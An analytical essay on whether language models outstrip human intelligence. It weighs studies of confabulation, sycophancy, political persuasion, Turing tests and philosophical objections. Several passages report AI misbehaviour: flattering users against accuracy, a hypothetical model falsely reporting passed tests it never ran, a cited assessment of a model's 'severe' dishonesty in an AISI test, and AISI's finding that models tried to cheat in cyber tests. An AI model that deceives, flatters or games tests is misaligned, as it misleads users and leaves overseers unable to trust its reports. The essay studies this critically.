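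People have been given a test similar to PhantomBench. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Models likewise do much better when the question allows that its subject may not exist.

### Whether confabulation counts against intelligence

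Critics often argue that models make things up and are therefore less intelligent than people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in 2023 that people confabulate all the time too. Chen and colleagues answer several other objections similarly.

The reply works against the claim that confabulation rules out intelligence, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were intelligent. It works less well against the claim that models are worse than people in this respect. People mostly confabulate about their own motives and memories, where they expect to have an answer. Few would name a date if asked for a stranger's birthday, let alone three different dates. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams but add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, though the Cincinnati survey suggests that many don't learn it very well.

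Whether models confabulate more often than people is unknown, because nobody seems to have given both the same questions under the same rules. A fair comparison would also have to count right answers as well as errors. Suppose a careful person gets 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and declines the rest. (The 5% is invented, but the questions are specialized and cover many fields.) With one point for each right answer and a penalty of *L* points for each error, she would score 5 per 100 questions and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12*L*. The model scores higher unless the penalty for an error is more than about six times the credit for a right answer. Errors about trivia rarely do enough harm to justify such a penalty, but errors about drug doses easily could, and the careful person would then score higher.

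A person who is guessing often hesitates or sounds unsure, while a model's invented date reads like a correct one. But people with false memories can be sincere and confident, and asking them again may only strengthen the memory. A model's inventions often change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's dates did, so a user can catch many of them by asking twice in separate sessions, though not the ones the model repeats.

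Knowing one's limits seems the most important difference, because a system that can detect when it is guessing can decline to answer, search or ask for help. People are far from ideal at this too. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students to estimate quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in a year, by giving ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right figure. The right figure fell outside the range about 40% of the time.

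Models often contain information about their own uncertainty that doesn't appear in their answers. After pre-training, the confidence of GPT-4, a model from 2023, closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but it did so much less closely after reinforcement learning, according to calibration charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found components that by default made the model respond that it couldn't answer, and others that switched this response off when a name was familiar. This could happen even when the model had little information about the name, and it then made something up.

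Some confabulation therefore occurs more because training teaches a model to use its knowledge and its sense of its limits badly than because it lacks either. Whether confabulation counts against the claim that models are more intelligent than humans depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula would penalize a model for confabulating wherever the environment penalizes wrong answers, whatever the cause. Chollet's measure would count it only if it made learning new skills less efficient. On the expert reading, it counts heavily, because recognizing the questions one can't answer is part of a specialist's skill, and Fable 5.2 still gives wrong answers to most of the questions it can't answer instead of declining.

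## Flattery, slanting and deception

Some of the false or misleading answers that models give are more than bad guesses, because they depend on what the user believes or on what someone has told the model to argue. People who say that models manipulate information in this sense may mean any of four things. (Saying that models merely manipulate symbols without grasping them is a different charge.)

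Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model that would otherwise name Canberra as the capital of Australia agrees with a user who says it is Sydney. Selective presentation is giving true information but leaving out what might change the listener's mind, as when a model describes the salary in a job offer but doesn't mention that the company is close to bankruptcy. A model persuades by false claims when, for example, it is told to argue for a new tax and cites a study that doesn't exist. Deception is misleading someone on purpose, as when a model tells a programmer that the tests passed, though it never ran them, so that the programmer will accept its work.

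Deception is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on why the model produced the falsehood, and researchers disagree about whether models have purposes. Developers do use similar terms, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called a model's conduct in a UK AI Security Institute test "a severe form of dishonesty".

Sycophancy is easier to measure, but agreement alone doesn't prove it, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said.

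### How training can reward agreement

When developers train a language model on people's choices between answers, they often use a second network, called a reward model, that learns to predict those choices and scores the language model's answers. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model will learn to favor agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows. In an idealized version of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

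old probability × e^(β × *r*)

where *r* is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a user is mistaken, the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With a β of 1, the model will agree 40% of the time after training, and with a β of 2, 65%. If corrections score higher, the same formula makes the model agree less.

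To see which case is more common, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored the replies with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the endorsements scored higher for roughly 30–40%, and training on those questions would push a model toward error.

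The human choices show only a mild preference for agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three collections of such choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. Much of this preference was harmless because the users were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of agreement grew to 23 percentage points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often for the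 same kind of claim, so the preference depends a lot on whom developers ask and how.

Human approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after the later preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Training on example answers raised it by 27 to 35 points on one of the three tests, which looks for advice that validates users and accepts their premises. Human approval may still contribute indirectly, because developers often take example answers from older models, which may have learned to flatter from people's ratings.

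OpenAI's experience in 2025 fits the approval explanation better. On April 24, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

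OpenAI says it released the update because the new version did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback. Such feedback is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users may like a model that flatters them.

### What flattery does to users

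The best evidence on users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Across all their tests, they report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

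The people in this comparison were mostly strangers writing online, who had little reason to spare anyone's feelings. Friends would probably have been gentler, so the gap between models and ordinary human advisers may be smaller than the one measured here. The models tested are also old now.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues then tested whether such replies change people's minds. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right (1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship (0.49 points). When participants only imagined a conflict and read one reply, the effects were roughly twice as large. In letters they wrote to the other person,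 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Participants trusted the affirming replies more, rated them 9–15% higher in quality, and were more willing to come back for advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more contrite. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This selective presentation is harder to catch than a false statement because every sentence in the reply may be true.

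Products that remember their users may make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Political persuasion

Flattery leaves people's opinions unchanged or strengthens them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study later published in *Science*, had 19 models try to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

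The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, thought to be considerably larger, moved them by 10.5. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

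But the claims became less accurate. Across the whole study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of claims accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, and in one experiment the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%. Training had a similar though smaller effect. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, downloadable models gained 2.3 points in persuasion and lost 2.2 in accuracy. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods has an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

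The number of claims a model made, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive, which suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to produce facts at that rate probably runs out of well-supported ones and starts to confabulate. The models aimed to change people's minds because the researchers had instructed them to.

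These results show considerable ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Anyone who considers persuasion a mental ability has to count this in the models' favor, even if many of their factual claims were wrong.

### Three witnesses

The argument against the models' intelligence runs as follows:

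1. Models distort information.
2. A highly intelligent system would not distort information.
3. Therefore, models are not more intelligent than humans.

The first premise is true of the models in these studies, at least some of the time. The second is doubtful, as a human example shows. Suppose the getaway car in a robbery is green, but three witnesses tell the police it was blue. One barely saw it in the dark and is guessing. Another saw that it was green but says blue because the officer seems to expect it. The third also saw that it was green but says blue because the driver is her brother.

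Only the ignorant witness doesn't know the answer, and nobody would call her unintelligent for failing to see a color at night. The flatterer knows the answer and has noticed what the officer wants to hear. The liar has the hardest task because she has to guess what the police already know and keep her story consistent with it. If a false statement were a sign of low intelligence, it would count equally against all three witnesses, and cleverer people would never lie. The second premise would be more plausible with "trustworthy" instead of "highly intelligent", but then the conclusion would be only that models are less trustworthy than they should be.

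Distortion does not prove intelligence either. A program that answered "You're right" to everything would be perfectly sycophantic without being intelligent. Lying is evidence of ability only when the liar takes account of what the listener knows. A system's abilities and the tendencies it acquires in training can also vary separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its cybersecurity tests that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not try consistently more or less often.

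### Separating ability from aim

A wrong answer alone doesn't show why a model got the question wrong. To find out more, a tester can ask the question again in fresh sessions, once on its own and once with the user's opinion added. If the model is wrong both times, it probably doesn't know the answer. If it is right when asked the question on its own but wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, it was able to answer correctly and something about the suggestion overrode that ability.

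Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 neutrally worded questions correctly, but gets 20 of those 80 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. Its sycophancy rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The 20 questions it missed from the start are left out because the suggestion could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Models sometimes change their answers even without a suggestion, so the tester should also repeat the neutral questions. If 5 of the 80 answers go wrong on the repeat, the user's opinion probably caused only about 15 of the 20 changes.

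Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this test on 14 downloadable models with about 42,000 factual questions, and added a condition in which the user suggests the right answer. Every model did best with a correct suggestion and worst with an incorrect one. Larger models were better at holding on to their correct answers but no better at recovering from their own errors.

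Average accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt said "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong. This drop probably exaggerates the problem, because the user has just said what "we" think, and a model that repeats it has arguably answered the question. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert caused the next largest drop, 16 points. Whether the user claimed to be an expert hardly mattered.

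### Whether giving way is a lack of intelligence

The witness who flatters still believes the car was green. Another witness might hear the officer say "It was blue, wasn't it?" and come to believe it, abandoning something he knew a minute earlier for no good reason. If responsiveness to truth is part of intelligence, as seems plausible, a system that changes its beliefs this way lacks some intelligence, however much it knows.

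Some evidence suggests that models resemble this witness more than the flatterer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models also followed such claims when they came from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models behaved much the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

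Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. This would explain why a reliable source influences models more than the user does, whereas a simple wish to please would not. The private grader is weaker evidence, because a habit acquired by pleasing people in training could persist when nobody is there to please. Either way, the model's judgment is partly at fault, so the distinction between ability and aim is less clear here than for the liar.

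A model can resist users' suggestions and still show poor judgment. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But when the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. An ideal reasoner would give little weight to a bare assertion and a great deal to good evidence, but Opus rejected most suggestions from either source and Sonnet accepted most of them.

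People also go along with wrong answers. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. They agreed with the group about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Much of their conformity was therefore flattery or embarrassment rather than a change of mind. Nobody seems to have given people and current models the same questions with the same false suggestions, so it is unclear which are more easily swayed.

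Giving way to users' opinions matters a great deal if the claim that models are more intelligent is read as a comparison with human experts. People often come to a doctor or lawyer with an opinion, and an adviser who adopts most of what clients suggest is least useful to those who are mistaken.

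## Whether performance without understanding counts as intelligence

Some critics would not change their minds even if models stopped inventing facts and flattering users. They hold that intelligence requires understanding, and that a system can give right answers without it. Four professors who worked together at the University of California, San Diego, reject this view. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does.

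### The case for human-level intelligence

Their argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence is breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in many areas such as mathematics, language, science, and practical and creative work.
2. People attribute it to one another on the basis of behavior, because they can't look inside each other's heads.
3. The same standard should apply to machines.
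4. The behavior of current models meets that standard.

The second premise relies on inference to the best explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn concludes that it has rained, because rain explains the water better than anything else she can think of. In the same way, intelligence seems to be the best explanation when a stranger talks sensibly and solves problems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes parts of the comment, reports that the comment treats no single test as decisive and lets evidence accumulate.

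To support the first premise, they list four things that general intelligence does not require. According to Johnson, these are perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working, and superhuman abilities. Nearly everyone would fail if the first two were required.

For the fourth premise, they sort the evidence into three ascending levels: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They claim only that models have reached the first two, so even if their argument succeeded completely, it would show that models match people, not that they surpass them.

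The third level demands exceptional discoveries, and two mathematical results from late 2026 bear on it. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would meet that demand, and Claude did most of the technical work on that proof. OpenAI's agents needed even less mathematical guidance in their work on Navier–Stokes. These results make a good case that the models have reached the third level in mathematics, but not in several fields at once, and people, not the models, posed both problems.

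The first premise is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost every cognitive task a human can. Yet they call requiring a body a human-centered bias, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that their own definition is human-centered, so they can't exclude tasks that involve movement just because only humans and other animals do them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI.

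They also argue that slow learning does not matter, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so they are assuming that his definition is wrong.

### What the Turing test measured

The lowest level is named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Johnson cites *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human witness in four others. Judges chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick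 the machine 50% of the time.

| Machine | Told to play a character | Told only to seem human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | not applicable | 23% |

The models are old, but the test's design shows what success in it requires. In the instructions, the character was an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, left out periods, mostly answered in fewer than five words, and neither had nor pretended to have "expansive world knowledge". GPT-4.5 therefore did best when it hid its broad knowledge, which is one of its main strengths.

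In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged the chatbot ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that they didn't know something an AI should know. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not measure intelligence directly. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate means that judges found it more humanlike than the actual people, not that they found it more intelligent.

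Jones and Bergen also argue that stylistic tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in each round. That conclusion is doubtful, since a trick can also win a direct comparison if judges pay attention to style. A newer experiment suggests that they do. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish with GPT-5.2, which wrote its own instructions for playing a human. Judges had no time limit and completed 36 games. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right.

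At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance. But with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen suggest using the test to measure whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier version of the test among rock climbers, a model used the slang correctly but could not talk convincingly about fear.

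*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of the American study, reports that three systems won at least half their games. This is good evidence that models can hold a short conversation as people do. It adds little to the case for intelligence, which depends much more on expert-level performance.

### The same answers by different methods

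In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing an approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence under new conditions, and that success on benchmarks doesn't establish such competence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that quite different processes can produce the same behavior. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. This, they say, doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons were trained to do. The example only partly supports their argument, because sorting new pictures already takes more than memory. But a pigeon can't use the category for anything else,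 and researchers can test whether a model can.

Their main evidence on models is an experiment in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, were given the home-page text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with 85–97% of the "unreliable" ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by fixed criteria. They did less well on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

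When the models explained their ratings of unreliable sites, words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" appeared often. Loru and colleagues infer that the models rely on associations between words and do not reason about the evidence. The models could also rate many sites from the web address alone. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the page. It may have just remembered the sites' reputations, as a well-read person would.

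In another part of the study, models and non-experts followed the same procedure, which included choosing criteria from a list, but the models prioritized different criteria than the people did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people often withheld judgment when evidence was thin, while models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly marked as uncertain.

Gilestro finds the interpretation unfair. He reports that the human participants did no better than chance against NewsGuard's ratings, yet the researchers described the participants' approach as a different method and the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. His complaint is reasonable, but he gives the models' agreement with NewsGuard as 85–97% without mentioning that the figure covers only unreliable sites.

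Being confident regardless of the strength of the evidence makes a judge less intelligent, because it leads to avoidable mistakes. Merely using different criteria doesn't, especially if the judge is right more often. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that these older models are overconfident than that they have no judgment at all.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current systems lack persistent goals, handle long chains of reasoning badly and depend on people to set up and check their work. They discount solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems stayed open only because they were obscure. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem, which are both famous. Their other explanation, that models search and recombine known techniques, fits the Navier–Stokes proof better,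 but it also fits much of what human mathematicians do.

Economic evidence is less informative. One cited estimate is that automation with AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but companies can be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons such as cost, law or distrust. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not a part of it.

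### Explaining a model by its mechanism

Alfredo Vannacci, another critic who wrote to *Nature*, objects to treating people and machines alike. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) says that when we attribute intelligence to people, we have no other explanation of their behavior. He argues that we do have another explanation for models, because engineers built them to predict tokens and this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He would accept AGI only on evidence that the mechanism can't fully account for a system's behavior. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he grants that a model's workings are too complex to trace easily, but says this doesn't make them mysterious.

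No machine could meet the demand that its behavior go beyond what its mechanism explains, because such behavior would violate the laws of physics. By the same standard, humans would count as unintelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, and nobody should accept that conclusion.

Two explanations of the same behavior can both be true if they describe different levels. When a calculator shows 56, an engineer can explain the result by the state of its transistors, and a teacher can explain it as 7 multiplied by 8. "It predicts the next token" describes how developers trained a model and what it outputs, but not how the model computes that output.

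The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He says that inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including how a thing came about. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people were making convincing artificial fruit.

A little probability shows what is right about this. In the simplest form,

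odds after = odds before × (chance of the behavior with understanding ÷ chance of it without)

It isn't prejudice to treat an exam pass as weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a student, because the model may have read the questions in training. Suppose, using invented figures, that a student who understands the law has a 90% chance of passing and one who doesn't has a 5% chance. If the odds that the student understands were even before the exam, a pass raises them to 18 to 1. If a model has the same 90% chance with understanding but a 60% chance without it, a pass raises even odds only to 1.5 to 1.

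The difference shrinks when the questions are new, because memory helps much less. It would shrink further if researchers could look inside the model and find something other than memory. Gilestro accepts that a model's history counts as evidence, but asks readers to imagine the same model arriving in an alien probe. Many people would find it easier to call that model intelligent, although it would work the same way.

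Maudlin thinks output alone, however good, could never be enough for intelligence. He relies on a 1981 argument about a machine that looks up its answers.

### The room, the table and the parrot

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table that holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block argued that it would pass the Turing test without being intelligent, and that any intelligence it showed would belong to the people who filled in the table.

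The usual answer is that no one could build a table of every possible conversation. Even if each conversation were only 100 words long and each word could be any of just 10, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gilestro adds that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up at least 4,000, so the model can't be a table of everything it was trained on. He concedes that it can still have memorized particular passages, and that ordinary file compression also saves space without understanding anything.

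Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, because Block's example shows that good behavior and intelligence are different things even if the table is impossible. He is right about the definition of intelligence. A purely behavioral definition, such as Legg and Hutter's, would give the table credit for every reply, whereas Chollet's would give it none for learning. But the example gives no reason to think that actual models work like the table, and their size is a good reason to think they don't.

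John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies to computer programs in general. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

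The standard reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what the characters meant. His critics respond that the man would be carrying out a second process, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

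Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that no single neuron understands anything, though a brain does. This shows that a whole can understand when its parts don't, but not that the room understands. The argument thus ends in conflicting intuitions, and the room's answers can't resolve the conflict because Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect.

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They said the models stitch together pieces of text according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Gilestro thinks this was a reasonable description of the models of that time. People still apply it to current models, often by saying that a model is "just" predicting the next token.

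*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that if language models are just next-token predictors, then humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected people for leaving descendants. A simple training goal can produce a complicated system, and a system that has to predict what people write may need to represent what they know and want. The paper adds that developers now also train models on feedback and on problems with checkable answers.

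The comparison with evolution shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that models think, since evolution also produced bacteria, which don't. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case, and they exempt Searle from their criticism because he says what he thinks is missing. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss a related mistake among people who study language, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman".

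In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed form of the parrot argument. They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon produces "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often follow such a question in its training text. They argue that it can suggest explanations in the same way, because its training text contains so many, but can't check them against reality.

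This claim is usefully definite about what models can't do. It is largely correct for a network without tools, though it is also true of a person locked in a windowless room who wonders whether the lawn is wet. It is not true of agents. A model playing an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game has to guess a rule, try a move and revise the guess when the move fails. Floridi and colleagues say their point is proved if a model needs other systems to test its answers. That is fair if the question is about the network alone, but people also use their eyes and instruments to check their explanations.

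### Looking inside the network

A model that only reproduced surface patterns in text would not need an internal picture of what the text describes. Researchers have looked for such a picture in several experiments. Gilestro describes a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's disks. The model was never shown a board or told that one existed.

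The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program for reading some fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe could identify with high accuracy which squares were empty and which held a black or white disk. But the list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe might have computed the board itself instead of finding it in the network. Li and colleagues therefore also altered the network's internal board. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal in the altered position, so it was using the board to make its predictions.

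Adam Karvonen found the same in 2024 with a small network trained on written chess games. Probes recovered the pieces' positions and whether a king was in check. The network also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, presumably because weak and strong players make different moves, and Karvonen could manipulate that estimate. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the latitude and longitude of cities and the dates of historical events from general language models in the Llama 2 family, though the models had not been trained on maps or timelines as such.

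These results contradict the claim that language models contain only statistics about which words occur together. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network was trained on nothing else, so its success doesn't show that a general model represents a hospital ward or a family quarrel equally well. Finding a city's coordinates with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses them when someone asks for directions. And a critic can still say that an internal board is only a useful device for predicting moves.

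Chen and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which any system that can answer "what if" questions correctly has a world model. A language model could in principle do that by recalling many similar cases, so the Othello experiment is better evidence than correct answers alone.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks much of the denial of machine intelligence would persist whatever the evidence. In what he calls the mimicry trap, people decide in advance that some kind of being can't have an ability, and when it performs well, they describe the performance as imitation.

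Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written them. In 1772, eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He named no fault that a better poem could have corrected. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the error, not the wrongs involved.

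He proposes seven tests for such reasoning. Failing any one of three of them is enough to show that a position is in the trap:

- Its defenders can't name any evidence that would change their minds.
- They appeal to a missing quality that nobody could observe.
- Their conclusion follows from what the thing is, whatever it does.

Four other signs count only as part of a pattern. Critics may hold machines to a higher standard than people, replace a criterion once machines have met it, object to how a machine works when its results are good, or treat learning from examples as disqualifying. Any of these can be justified in a particular case. For instance, critics are right to check whether a model saw the test questions in training, but not to assume that this explains every success.

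Gilestro also says skeptics should state in advance a result that would change their minds. Researchers must be able to test for it, and it must also count as evidence in a human or an animal. He accepts several doubts that can meet these conditions, such as doubt about whether a model's words connect to perception and action.

This demand is useful, but it needs two qualifications. First, a claim that no behavior could refute is not necessarily false or prejudiced. Searle's view could be true even though no test would reveal it, and he argued for it with an example. Second, not everyone who rejects the Turing test changed their standard after a model passed. Block objected to the test more than forty years earlier, as Gilestro partly acknowledges.

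Chen and colleagues excuse models for inventing facts, having no body, learning slowly and not setting their own goals. Each excuse has some merit. But if every failure is excused, no result can count against their position, so they too should say in advance what result would. One reasonable choice would be a broad set of new tasks that most educated adults can do in an hour, at which the best models do clearly worse.

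### Objections that a test could settle

Some of these objections imply that models will fail in ways researchers can look for, while others would stand however well models performed.

| Objection | Failure it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models only approximate intelligence | Breakdown under new conditions, confidence on thin evidence | Mixed |
| Models are stochastic parrots | No internal picture of what text describes, failure on truly new problems | Largely against it |
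| Models can't check their explanations | No recovery from a wrong guess | Against it for agents with tools |
| Models look up answers | Failure on anything not stored | Against it as a general account, though models memorize some text |
| The mechanism explains everything | None | None could count |
| Running a program is not understanding | None | None could count |

The first objection matters most for the comparison with people, because there is evidence on both sides. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is evidence that models don't generally break down under new conditions. But when Fable 5.2 can't answer a question correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, which suggests misplaced confidence. New results could reasonably change someone's view in either direction.

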